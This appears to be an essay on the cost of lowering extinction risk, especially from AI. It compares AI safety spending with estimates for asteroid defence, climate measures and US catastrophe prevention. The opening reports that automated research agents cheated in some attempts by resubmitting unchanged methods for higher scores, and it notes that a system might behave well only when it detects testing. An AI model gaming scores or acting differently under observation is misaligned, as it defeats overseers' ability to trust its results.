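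People still chose which failures to study, and they built and checked the tests the agents relied on. This human work could become a bottleneck. Harder failures would also take longer to study. If a failure appears only after an AI agent has worked for three days, each trial takes 144 times as long as the experiment's half-hour training runs, and a 48-hour search couldn't complete even one. The automated researchers also need monitoring. A monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often when an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

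### From measured failures to extinction risk

Chen and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, in which a weaker model helped train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, close to the 72 per cent scored by the version that Anthropic released after full safety training.

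Those behaviours may not include the ones that matter most for extinction. Reducing social bias in a small model is useful, but a small model isn't capable of killing everyone. Deception and power seeking are more relevant, but a future system might behave well in tests because it detects that it is being tested, or fail in a way that nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and they didn't check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

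Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain how automated research could go wrong even if the AI systems doing it are not trying to sabotage it. Much of the work of making advanced AI safe involves judgments that people find hard to check, such as whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe. The AI systems doing the research could make systematic errors in these judgments that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A company would then release a dangerous system believing it was safe.

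Safety spending could increase the risk of extinction if it funds flawed research that makes a dangerous system look safe. Suppose a system has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction if released, and its developer would not release it without convincing evidence of safety. If the developer releases it because of flawed research, that research has raised the probability of extinction by as much as 5 percentage points, however many findings it produced. The models in the previous section leave out this possibility because they assume that research either helps or does nothing.

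Nobody has measured how much AI safety research lowers the probability of human extinction. Funders can count the researchers they pay for, and experiments can show that a training method makes a model deceive people less often, but any estimate of how much these reduce the chance of extinction rests entirely on judgment. Human extinction has never happened, so there is no data on how its frequency changes with spending. Researchers can study smaller accidents, but a method that prevents those might not work on a system capable of defeating every attempt to control it.

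### Spillovers to AI development

Safety research may also speed up the development of dangerous AI. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop methods of training models on human preferences, which also made chatbots more useful and easier to sell. The automated-researcher experiment could have a similar effect. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples, while Tülu 3, an openly published training programme, used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers. If so few examples are enough in practice, companies could release well-behaved products sooner. Developers could also use the same cycle of proposing and testing methods to make models more capable. Chen and colleagues worry that safety may improve more slowly than capability.

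One reply is that companies would make most of this progress anyway. If safety staff are 3 per cent of the workforce, and a tenth of their work helps development as much as ordinary development work does, they contribute about 0.3 per cent of the total effort. They could make a much larger difference to safety, which few other people work on. This reply is persuasive for routine research but less so for unusual discoveries, since one new training method can matter more to development than thousands of ordinary improvements.

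To decide whether a project is worthwhile, a funder would have to weigh how much it directly lowers the risk of extinction against how much it raises that risk by bringing dangerous AI systems forward. Suppose a project directly lowers the risk by 10 in a million but brings those systems forward by one day. If an extra month of preparation would lower the risk by 300 in a million, losing a day adds 10 in a million and cancels the benefit. If the project brings the systems forward by only an hour, it keeps about 96 per cent of the benefit. The sizes of both effects are guesses, but a funder can reduce the harmful one by favouring work that is of little use for building more capable systems, such as ways to detect an AI agent that is sabotaging its own research.

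## Estimating what it costs to lower extinction risk

Without measurements of how much safety research lowers extinction risk, a funder can use the cost of reducing other dangers as a guide. Michael Wulfsohn took this approach in a 2016 article for AI Impacts. He estimated the yearly cost of asteroid defence, cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit warming), and how much each would reduce the probability of extinction between 2015 and 2100. He then scaled each cost to a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, for example from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent.

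| Measure | Cost per year | Fall in extinction risk, 2015–2100 | Scaled yearly cost of a 0.01% fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid defence | $250 million | 0.000043% | $58.1 billion |
| Emission cuts | $1.2–3.1 trillion | 0.0088% | $1.3–3.5 trillion |
| Geoengineering | $1–10 billion | 0.0088% | $1.1–11.4 billion |

The overall range of $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion a year runs from the cheapest geoengineering to the most expensive emission cuts.

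### Checking the arithmetic

An asteroid or comet at least 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and Wulfsohn counts every such impact as an extinction. There are 86 years from 2015 to 2100, counting both ends, so the risk over the period is

86 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.000086%.

He assumes that a defence programme would work half the time, a figure he takes from an earlier study by Jason Matheny. That gives the fall of 0.000043 per cent in extinction risk. A fall of 0.01 per cent is about 233 times as large, and scaling up the $250 million cost in proportion gives roughly $58.1 billion.

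The $250 million a year comes from the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), where it is the highest of three funding levels the committee calls "somewhat arbitrary". It would pay for a survey to find 90 per cent of nearby objects at least 140 metres across and a mission to try changing the path of one of them. The committee expected to need this much for less than ten years. Wulfsohn counts it for all 86 years, which brings the total to $21.5 billion instead of at most $2.5 billion. If ten years of spending were enough, the scaled cost would fall to about $6.8 billion a year. But a test on one asteroid would not provide a working defence against a 10-kilometre object, which AI Impacts says may be impossible to deflect with current technology. If the programme worked 5 per cent of the time instead of 50, the scaled cost would be ten times higher.

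The calculation for emission cuts starts from *Climate Shock*, a book by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman. They put the chance of at least 6°C of warming at 11 per cent if greenhouse gases reach the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and at 1.2 per cent if they reach only 500. Moving from the higher level to the lower one therefore removes 89 per cent of that chance. Wulfsohn applies the same proportion to a separate estimate, a 0.01 per cent probability that climate change ends civilisation or human life:

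0.01% × (11 − 1.2) ÷ 11 = 0.0089%.

He gives 0.0088 per cent, which looks like a small slip. It changes the scaled costs by only about 1 per cent.

Wulfsohn uses climate models in which this reduction costs 1 to 2 per cent of the present value of world output or consumption up to 2100. That ranges from $24.3 trillion, measured in consumption, to $63.8 trillion, measured in output. To convert these sums into equal yearly costs, he divides them by $20.68, the present value of paying $1 at the start of each of the 86 years at a 5 per cent discount rate. This gives $1.18 trillion to $3.09 trillion a year. Dividing again by 0.88, to scale the fall in risk up from 0.0088 to 0.01 per cent, gives $1.3 trillion to $3.5 trillion a year.

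For geoengineering, $1 billion and $10 billion divided by 0.88 give $1.1 billion and $11.4 billion. This division is correct, but Wulfsohn has no separate estimate of how much geoengineering would lower the risk, so he reuses the figure for emission cuts. He also warns that geoengineering carries risks, especially if governments manage it badly. If it removed a risk of 0.0088 per cent but created one of 0.0044 per cent, its scaled cost would double. The bottom of the overall range therefore has the least evidence behind it.

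### Yearly costs and total costs

Each row pairs a yearly cost with a reduction in risk over 86 years, so a single payment of $1.1 billion buys only a small part of the 0.01 per cent reduction. Comparing these figures with a one-off grant, or with the later estimates below, requires converting the yearly costs into totals.

| Measure | Total cost of a 0.01% fall, no discounting | Present value at 5% |
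| --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid defence | $5.0 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Emission cuts | $115–302 trillion | $28–73 trillion |
| Geoengineering | $98–977 billion | $23–235 billion |

AI Impacts left out totals because they depend on a discount rate, and people disagree about the right one. But the yearly cost of emission cuts already depends on a 5 per cent rate. AI Impacts said it would discuss discounting in a companion article on benefits, which seems never to have appeared. The wiki version of the costs article, last edited in November 2022, still describes the companion article as forthcoming.

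### A fall larger than the risk

The total risk of extinction from asteroids is only 0.000086 per cent, so even spending $58.1 billion a year on it could not lower extinction risk by 0.01 per cent. That scaled figure would be accurate only if there were 233 separate dangers like this one, each with its own $250 million programme. AI Impacts labels the scaled costs hypothetical for this reason.

The climate measures also fall slightly short of a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, since they remove 89 per cent of a 0.01 per cent risk. A reduction of that size is at least possible for AI, where many estimates of the risk are 1 per cent or more. Scaling is still useful for comparing how much different measures achieve per dollar at their planned size, but it doesn't show what a larger budget would achieve.

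### Costs shared with smaller disasters

A survey that looks for objects 140 metres across mainly protects people from impacts that would devastate a region. These happen about once every 30,000 years, more than 3,000 times as often as the impacts that might cause extinction. Attributing the survey's entire cost to reducing extinction risk therefore makes reducing that risk look more expensive than it is. Wulfsohn acknowledges this but doesn't correct for it.

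One correction is to subtract the value of the other benefits from the cost. If protection against smaller impacts is worth $240 million a year, protection against extinction costs the remaining $10 million, and the scaled cost falls from $58.1 billion to $2.3 billion. If protection against smaller impacts is worth more than $250 million a year, protection against extinction has no net cost.

Asteroid detection is probably in this last category. In *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, Newberry (2021) estimated that about $600 million had been spent on it so far. Before the surveys, the chance of an impact by an object between 1 and 10 kilometres across was about 1 in 5,000 per century. Newberry assumes that such an impact would kill 1.9 billion people and that early warning would have a 1-in-20 chance of preventing those deaths. Multiplying the three figures gives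 19,000 lives saved on average, at $31,600 each. At $10 million per life, the lives saved are worth $190 billion, about 300 times what the surveys cost. The 1-in-20 figure is a placeholder, but even if it is far too high, the surveys would still have been worth their cost without any benefit from preventing extinction.

Emission cuts also have large benefits apart from preventing extinction. Wagner and Weitzman suggest that passing 6°C might cost 10 to 30 per cent of world output. Lowering the chance of such warming by 9.8 percentage points avoids an expected loss of 1 to 3 per cent of output, roughly what the cuts cost. The losses would come later than the costs, so discounting would shrink them, but the cuts also limit the damage from milder warming. Treating the full $3.1 trillion a year as the cost of reducing extinction risk therefore greatly overstates that cost.

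AI safety research also has side benefits, such as fewer break-ins by AI agents. A government can subtract their value from the cost of lowering extinction risk because its citizens receive them. A foundation that cares only about extinction still pays the full cost unless someone else contributes.

### What counts as extinction, and over what period

The 0.01 per cent probability for climate change comes from Pamlin and Armstrong's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015). They estimated the probability of an "infinite impact", meaning that either all human life ends or civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. The probability of extinction alone must be lower, so the true cost of preventing it is higher. If one in ten of these disasters killed everyone, the scaled costs of emission cuts and geoengineering would be ten times as high.

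Pamlin and Armstrong call their numbers placeholders. They give climate change a 5 per cent chance of causing damage severe enough that an infinite impact could follow, so the 0.01 per cent figure implies that one would follow in only 1 in 500 of those cases. If it were 1 in 50, the scaled costs would fall to a tenth. Treating every 6°C scenario as an extinction would reduce the cost of emission cuts much further, to between $1.2 billion and $3.1 billion a year. The estimated cost therefore varies about a thousandfold depending on how well people are assumed to survive extreme warming.

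The time periods also don't match. Pamlin and Armstrong estimated most risks over 100 years but used 200 for climate change, because its effects take longer to appear. Wulfsohn puts the whole 200-year risk in a column headed 2015–2100. If the risk were spread evenly, only 43 per cent of it would fall in those 86 years, and each unit of risk removed before 2100 would cost 2.3 times as much. Since warming builds up slowly, the share before 2100 is probably smaller than that, which would raise the cost further.

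This matters less if spending before 2100 also protects people afterwards, as Wulfsohn assumes for simplicity. That assumption is reasonable for emission cuts, since avoiding carbon dioxide emissions also prevents harm after 2100, but less so for geoengineering, which may have to continue for as long as greenhouse gas levels stay high. If it does have to continue past 2100, its total cost has to include the later spending.

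### From asteroids and climate to AI

Wulfsohn chose asteroids and climate change partly because cost data were available and partly because he thought dealing with them might resemble making AI safe. All three are unprecedented tasks, often on a global scale, that need sophisticated technology. But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path years ahead, and it won't change course in response to a defence programme, whereas a capable AI system might behave differently when people test it. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that extinction would require events that were either very improbable in the past or entirely unprecedented. The probability of a large impact can be calculated from the geological record, but there is no comparable record for AI.

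Cost estimates for one danger can be applied to another in more than one way. Wulfsohn carries over the cost of each 0.01 per cent fall in risk. Asteroid defence does badly on this measure mainly because the risk is so small that even halving it removes very little. A funder could instead carry over the share of the risk that a given budget removes. The table shows the results if each programme, at its original cost, removed the same share of a 1 per cent extinction risk from AI as it does of the risk it was designed for.

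| Measure used as a stand-in | Share of risk removed | Yearly cost of a 0.01% fall, original | Yearly cost of a 0.01% fall, 1% AI risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid defence | 50% | $58.1 billion | $5 million |
| Emission cuts | 89% | $1.3–3.5 trillion | $13–35 billion |
| Geoengineering | 89% | $1.1–11.4 billion | $11–112 million |

In this version, asteroid defence is the cheapest option, at less than a ten-thousandth of its earlier estimated cost. There is no good evidence for this version either. It implies that $250 million a year would halve the risk from AI. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit about four times that amount in 2026, and nobody has shown that the risk has halved.

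The examples may understate the cost of the next AI safety measure, because data exist mostly for measures that governments are already taking or seriously considering, and these are likely to be more cost-effective. On the other hand, the scaled figures are average costs of complete programmes, which overstate the cost of the next step in a young field. This overstatement has shrunk as spending on AI safety has grown.

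Some measures, such as nuclear disarmament or an agreement between AI companies not to race, need hardly any spending. However, an agreement that slows AI also delays its benefits, and the lost output counts as a cost. If a one-year delay lowers world output by $500 billion and extinction risk by 0.1 per cent, it costs $50 billion for each 0.01 per cent reduction in risk. An agreement only to share safety tests could cost close to nothing.

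### Later estimates

Estimates of the cost of lowering extinction risk differ widely even for asteroids, as a calculation in Newberry's report shows. He put the chance of a 10-kilometre impact at 1 in 1.5 million per century before the surveys. He assumes that such an impact has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, whereas Wulfsohn counted every one as an extinction, and that defence works at least 5 per cent of the time, whereas Wulfsohn assumed half. With Newberry's minimum figures, the $600 million lowered extinction risk by about 1 in 3 billion, or $180 trillion for each 0.01 per cent. That is 36 times Wulfsohn's undiscounted total for asteroid defence, although the spending was 36 times smaller.

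Newberry also estimates that another $1.2 billion could remove the remaining risk of 1 in 150 million, which would cost $18 trillion for each 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the past price. But this treats 1 in 150 million as the chance of extinction. On his own assumptions, the chance of extinction was already 1 in 150 million before the surveys (1 per cent of 1 in 1.5 million), so the surveys would have achieved nothing. If 1 in 150 million is instead the remaining chance of an impact, and the 1 and 5 per cent assumptions still apply, the next $1.2 billion would reduce extinction risk at a price of $36,000 trillion for each 0.01 per cent, 200 times the past price. Marginal returns diminish this sharply because astronomers have already found nearly all the large asteroids.

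The surveys mainly showed that none of the large asteroids they tracked was on course to hit the Earth, and they didn't change any asteroid's path. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, proposes valuing such research by how much it improves the cost-effectiveness of later spending on global catastrophic risks. Suppose a funder with $1 billion can choose between a gamble with an even chance of lowering extinction risk by 20 in a million or by nothing, and an option certain to lower it by 8 in a million. Without more information, the funder picks the gamble, which lowers the risk by 10 in a million on average. A study that revealed in advance whether the gamble would work would raise the average to 14, because the funder could choose the certain option whenever the gamble would fail. The cost of each one-in-a-million cut would then fall from $100 million to about $71 million. Research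 into which AI dangers are real could be valuable for the same reason, even if it makes no system safer by itself.

In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) published three estimates he had made some years earlier for the charity evaluator SoGive. These estimates include AI directly and don't rely on asteroids or climate.

The lowest estimate is a bargain price for funders. He guesses that they have $3 billion to $15 billion for reducing existential risk, and that the total risk is 7 to 30 per cent. If that money were just enough to eliminate the risk, each reduction of 0.01 percentage points would cost about $5.4 million. He recommends that funders eagerly accept any project this cheap, but the calculation doesn't show that such projects exist.

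For the highest estimate, he imagines a world effort that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and lowers the risk from 100 per cent to zero. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $3 billion for each 0.01 per cent reduction in risk, and he would reject any project that costs more. This rule is sensible for a donor with better options but too strict for a government. In the country of 100 million people from the first section, a 0.01 per cent reduction is worth $100 billion, so he would reject a programme that achieved it for $50 billion even though the benefit would be twice the cost.

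The remaining estimate is the closest to a cost for AI safety. NunoSempere assumes that the field has 300 to 10,000 people, each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year for three to seven years, and that together they have lowered existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 per cent. This gives a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion for each 0.01 per cent reduction in risk. The staffing and salary figures could be checked, but the effect on risk is a guess, and it accounts for most of the range. SoGive thought the field's effect could be larger, its staff fewer and more expensive, and their careers shorter. Like Wulfsohn's figures, the estimate is an average for past work.

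| Source and method | Total cost of a 0.01% fall |
| --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, geoengineering | $98–977 billion |
| AI Impacts, asteroid defence | $5.0 trillion |
| Newberry, past asteroid surveys | $180 trillion |
| NunoSempere, funders' money divided by total risk | $5.4 million |
| NunoSempere, average cost of the AI safety field | $1.8 million–1.25 billion |
| NunoSempere, maximum world effort | $3 billion |

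AI safety looks cheaper than asteroid defence here mainly because the assumed risk is so much larger. Removing 1 per cent of a 10 per cent risk lowers extinction risk far more than eliminating the asteroid risk.

The estimated cost also depends on how one averages the uncertain figures. In NunoSempere's simulation of the AI safety field, the median cost of a 0.01 per cent fall in risk is $27 million, but the mean is about $94 billion. The mean is so high because the field achieves almost nothing in a few of the simulated cases, which makes the cost per unit of risk reduction enormous. A funder who wants the largest expected fall in risk should instead average the fall in risk per dollar. In the simulation, $1 million lowers the risk by 0.00136 per cent on average, equivalent to $7.4 million for each 0.01 per cent.

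Some published figures that look like costs are estimates of what reducing risk is worth to a funder. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, once used a value of $200 trillion for saving the world, or $20 billion for each 0.01 per cent. NunoSempere explains that at this price, reducing risk would be as good a buy as global health grants. He compares the figure to the value he places on good headphones, which are worth at least $6,000 to him but which he can buy for less than $500. A funder choosing between safety projects needs to know how much it actually costs to reduce the risk.

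He also cites an illustration by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which spending $8 billion to $20 billion lowers existential risk by 0.6 per cent. He converts this to between $1.6 million and $4 million for each 0.01 per cent, but the correct range is $133 million to $333 million. The mistake makes a project that is middling on his own scale look like one that funders should accept eagerly.

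## Valuing extinction risk by the lives of people now alive

The United States has about 330 million people, so a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction saves 330 American lives on average. At $10 million each, the cut is worth

330,000,000 × 0.000001 × $10,000,000 = $3.3 billion.

Charles Jones's model of AI spending starts from the same value of a life. The calculation requires an estimate of how much a project would lower the risk of extinction, but not of how likely extinction is.

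### A package of measures for the United States

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use this kind of calculation to argue that the American government spends far too little on preventing disasters. Their chapter appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection about the view that improving the long-term future is one of the main moral priorities of our time. They consider global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people, rather than extinction alone.

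They begin with Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%.

Spread evenly, that risk is about 1.85 per cent per decade. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so a disaster that kills 5 billion would kill at least five people in nine. An American's chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years is therefore about 1 per cent, which Shulman and Thornley say is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

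The AI and nuclear figures may be too high. Ord's AI figure includes scenarios in which humanity is permanently disempowered but most people survive. The nuclear figure assumes that any full-scale war would kill 5 billion people, mainly through famine, and Shulman himself thinks such a famine is less likely than the cited study suggests. The pandemic figure may be too low, because it leaves out pandemics that kill billions but after which civilisation recovers. These errors would not change the estimated benefits, because the calculation doesn't use the 1.85 per cent figure. That figure only helps to show that the assumed fall in risk is possible.

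Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures and estimate its cost over ten years.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
| --- | --- |
| Pandemic measures from the 2023 federal budget request, such as prototype vaccines and better protective equipment | $176.4 billion |
| A network that monitors water and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| More staff and money for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
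| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

They round the total up to $400 billion and assume that the package would lower the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or about a twentieth of the risk. To make this plausible, they ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that differ in everything we are unsure about, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the thought experiment only restates the assumption. They say that a full defence would need more detail than the chapter has room for.

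At $3.3 billion for each one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would be worth $3.3 trillion. Shulman and Thornley get a much lower figure because they choose cautious values for the other inputs.

| Assumption added | Value of a 0.1-point fall in risk |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone dies, $10 million per life | $3.3 trillion |
| Only five people in nine die | $1.8 trillion |
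| $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses | $1.3 trillion |
| The benefit arrives after ten years, discounted at 7% a year | $0.65 trillion |

Their own figure, with slightly different rounding, is $646 billion. That exceeds the $400 billion cost, so the package passes the cost-benefit test. They also calculate that about 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Those years are worth about $517 billion, so the package passes even if the benefits to everyone else are excluded.

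Shulman and Thornley consider a fall of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. The benefits of a fall that size are about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost, at a discount rate of 3 per cent and the department's main value of $11.8 million per life.

### Which parts of the package pass

On the cautious figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.062 percentage points. Nobody can say with any confidence whether it would lower the risk by more or less than that. Pandemic measures account for about $300 billion of the $320 billion cost. If their only benefit were preventing global catastrophes, they would have to remove about 15 per cent of the pandemic risk that Ord's estimate implies for the decade to justify that sum. The AI work costs at most $10 billion, so it breaks even if it removes only about 1/700 of the AI risk.

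So we can infer very little about AI safety research from the result for the whole package. The total would hardly change if that research achieved nothing, yet the research would be far more cost-effective than the package as a whole if it achieved a great deal.

Shulman and Thornley have a second argument for the pandemic measures that doesn't depend on unprecedented disasters, though nobody can yet make the same argument for AI safety. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the chance of one in any year is about 1 per cent. Lowering that to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost.

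Lower estimates of the risk make the AI work harder to justify. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, more than 200 people, including specialists and forecasters with strong track records ("superforecasters"), estimated the chance of various disasters. The superforecasters gave a 0.01 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, while the specialists gave 0.35 per cent. If the superforecasters were right, $10 billion of AI work would have to remove at least 15 per cent of the risk to break even. But AI has advanced a great deal since they made these forecasts.

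An informal post, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, applies Shulman and Thornley's method to these forecasts, though its author admits to not having checked the workings. At $7 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, a 1 per cent relative reduction in the risk of extinction from AI by 2050 would be worth about $3.4 billion to the United States using the superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.03 per cent, or about $125 billion using the specialists' estimate of 1.1 per cent. The risk estimate affects the result because the reduction is proportional to the risk. Shulman and Thornley don't need such an estimate because they assume a reduction of a fixed size.

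The value of each measure also depends on which others a government has already adopted. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with made-up numbers. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak, and better monitoring would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but whichever is adopted second removes only a quarter of a point. Marginal returns can therefore diminish even if every measure works as intended.

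### The case against a longtermist budget

Longtermists often argue for spending to reduce extinction risk by pointing to the enormous number of people who could live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think this argument would justify too much. If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, almost any sacrifice by people today is worthwhile for a tiny fall in the risk.

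Shulman and Thornley give examples of what a government that accepted this might do. It could pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build self-sustaining colonies whose residents are permanently cut off from the rest of the world. To fund these measures, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending on pensions and medical care. They call this policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place.

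This objection applies to one longtermist argument, not to every view that gives weight to future people. Someone can believe that a life in the year 3000 matters as much as one today and still think there are limits to what a government may demand of its citizens. Shulman and Thornley prefer ordinary cost-benefit analysis because it sets such limits.

They also claim that it would lower existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. They argue that the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and that those that fail it would add little. This is true only if returns diminish steeply, which they argue for but don't measure. Under the logarithmic returns in Cotton-Barratt's model, raising spending from $400 billion to $4 trillion would lower the risk by as much as raising it from $40 billion to $400 billion. A longtermist policy would then lower the risk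 considerably more, though at a very high price.

Some measures, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would let governments pay for these if citizens want them. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. They want longtermists to persuade people to care more about the future and to respect what citizens decide.

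### Completing AI Impacts' comparison

The same method can be used to estimate the benefits that AI Impacts meant to compare with its 2016 costs. Reducing extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, is worth $1,000 per person at $10 million per life. That comes to $330 billion for 330 million Americans, or $8.2 trillion for the world's 8.2 billion people if all are valued at the American rate.

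Dividing these benefits by the undiscounted costs over 86 years gives the benefit per dollar.

| Measure | Total cost | Benefit per dollar, Americans only | Benefit per dollar, whole world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheapest geoengineering | $98 billion | $3.40 | $84 |
| Asteroid defence | $5 trillion | $0.07 | $1.60 |
| Most expensive emission cuts | $300 trillion | $0.001 | $0.03 |

The benefits of the lowest-cost measure exceed its cost whether we count everyone in the world or only some of them, while the highest-cost measure isn't worth its cost either way. Each person counted adds $1,000 to the benefits, so asteroid defence needs about 5 billion people to break even and is worth its cost only if we count the whole world. The emission cuts would need about 300 billion people, nearly 40 times as many as are alive.

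NunoSempere estimates that the same fall in risk would cost the AI safety field between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion. Even at the top of that range, the benefit to Americans alone would be more than 260 times the cost. His range rests largely on guesswork, so the comparison can't show that the research is worthwhile, but it does show that the research could reduce risk by far less than he estimates and still be worth its cost.

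The $330 billion and $8.2 trillion are upper bounds on the benefits to people now alive. They assume that everyone alive today would still be alive when extinction happened, but most will die of something else before 2100. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, gives a rough way to correct for this. The average person is 38 and life expectancy is 70.5, which leaves about 32.5 years. If extinction is equally likely in each of the 86 years, the average person is exposed to only 38 per cent of the risk.

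This reduces the worldwide benefit from $8.2 trillion to about $3.1 trillion, and asteroid defence no longer passes the cost-benefit test. Lewis's figure is a little low, because people who have already reached 38 tend to live past 70.5. But people would need an average of about 52 years of life remaining for asteroid defence to break even. The American benefit falls to about $125 billion, which still covers the cost of the cheapest geoengineering.

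The correction is much smaller if the danger is close. About 6 per cent of Americans will die of other causes in the next ten years, so someone who expects the danger from AI within a decade can use the full figures with little error. Someone who expects it in 2090 would also have to count people who haven't been born to justify using those figures.

### National and global counting

A government spends its own citizens' money, so it has some reason to count only their lives. But Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so a government that counts only them ignores about 96 per cent of the deaths. The American-only column in the table is also biased against emission cuts, because other countries would pay much of the cost.

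The problem is worse for smaller and poorer countries. Suppose a country has a fifth of America's population and values each life at $2.5 million. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, their package would be worth about $46 billion to that country, roughly a ninth of the cost. The country would refuse to pay for the whole package, although it might gladly pay a share.

Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It is worth only $646 billion to the United States, but a group of countries could split the cost so that each gains. As a precedent for counting foreigners directly, they mention that the Biden administration included harm to people in other countries when it estimated the damage from carbon dioxide.

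The value of a statistical life is much lower in many countries than in the United States, because people with less money can pay less for safety. If it averaged $1 million outside the United States, a 0.01-point fall in risk would be worth $1.1 trillion worldwide instead of $8.2 trillion, and asteroid defence would fail a cost-benefit test by a wide margin.

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* instead values all people equally, whatever their age or wealth. This is ethically attractive, but it means the $8.2 trillion is no longer what people would pay. For many of the world's poorest people, $1,000 is more than a year's income, and they would rather spend it on food or medicine than on a one-in-10,000 fall in the risk of extinction. Local values are the better guide to what a poor country should spend from its own budget. When rich countries are paying, there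 seems little reason to count a life in Malawi for less than one in Ohio.

A foundation that values everyone equally still shouldn't pay $10 million to save a life if it can save one for less elsewhere. A comment on *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses a figure of about $5,000 per life saved for charities that distribute malaria nets. At that price, a 0.01-percentage-point fall in extinction risk, which saves 820,000 lives on average, is worth $4.1 billion to the foundation. That is a two-thousandth of the $8.2 trillion it would be worth at $10 million per life, but more than the upper end of NunoSempere's range for AI safety.

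### Small risks and large ones

American agencies base the value of a statistical life mainly on the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs, while European agencies more often ask people what they would pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying, often about one in 10,000.

For each person, a fall of 0.01 percentage points in extinction risk is the same size as an ordinary safety improvement, such as a safer car, even though the danger is to the whole species. The package is also affordable per person. Its benefit of $646 billion works out to less than $200 a year for each American over the decade, and its cost to about $120 a year.

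The method fails for large reductions in risk because it produces sums that people could not pay. At $10 million per life, removing a 10 per cent risk of death would be worth $1 million to each person, which is more than most people have. Avoiding certain extinction would be worth $82,000 trillion to the world, more than 1,000 times its output in 2014. These totals are safe for valuing a small fall in risk, but not for deciding what to pay to eliminate a large one.

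Martin and Pindyck (2021), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, avoid the problem by expressing deaths as an equivalent drop in consumption. Willingness to pay is then a share of what people consume, which can't exceed 100 per cent. They find that people would give up 10 per cent or more of their annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. An earlier draft, *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, explains that averting deaths is worth much more than averting an equal loss of consumption because someone who loses a little consumption loses only the least valuable part of it, while someone who dies loses all of it.

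Under this approach, a society also can't value the removal of each danger separately, because paying to remove one leaves people with less to spend on the next. People who would pay 15 per cent of their consumption to remove any one of ten dangers can't pay 150 per cent to remove them all.

### Age

Wage studies cover people of working age, but extinction would also kill children and the elderly. One way to allow for this is to value years of life instead of lives. Shulman and Thornley estimate that a catastrophe that killed every American would take away about 14.6 billion years of life, or 44 years per person. At $100,000 per year of life, the benefit of their package falls from $646 billion to $412 billion, just enough to cover its cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, the benefit would be about $206 billion, which is less than the cost. Shulman and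 Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure dates from the mid-1990s and that adjusting it for inflation and economic growth since then would more than double it.

Lewis did a similar calculation for the whole world, which then had 7.6 billion people with 247 billion years of life left between them. He assumed a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century and a project that removes a hundredth of that risk at a cost of $1 billion every year. His simulation gave an average cost of $9,200 per year of life saved. He concluded that the project would be less cost-effective than the best global health charities but more cost-effective than much of the healthcare in rich countries.

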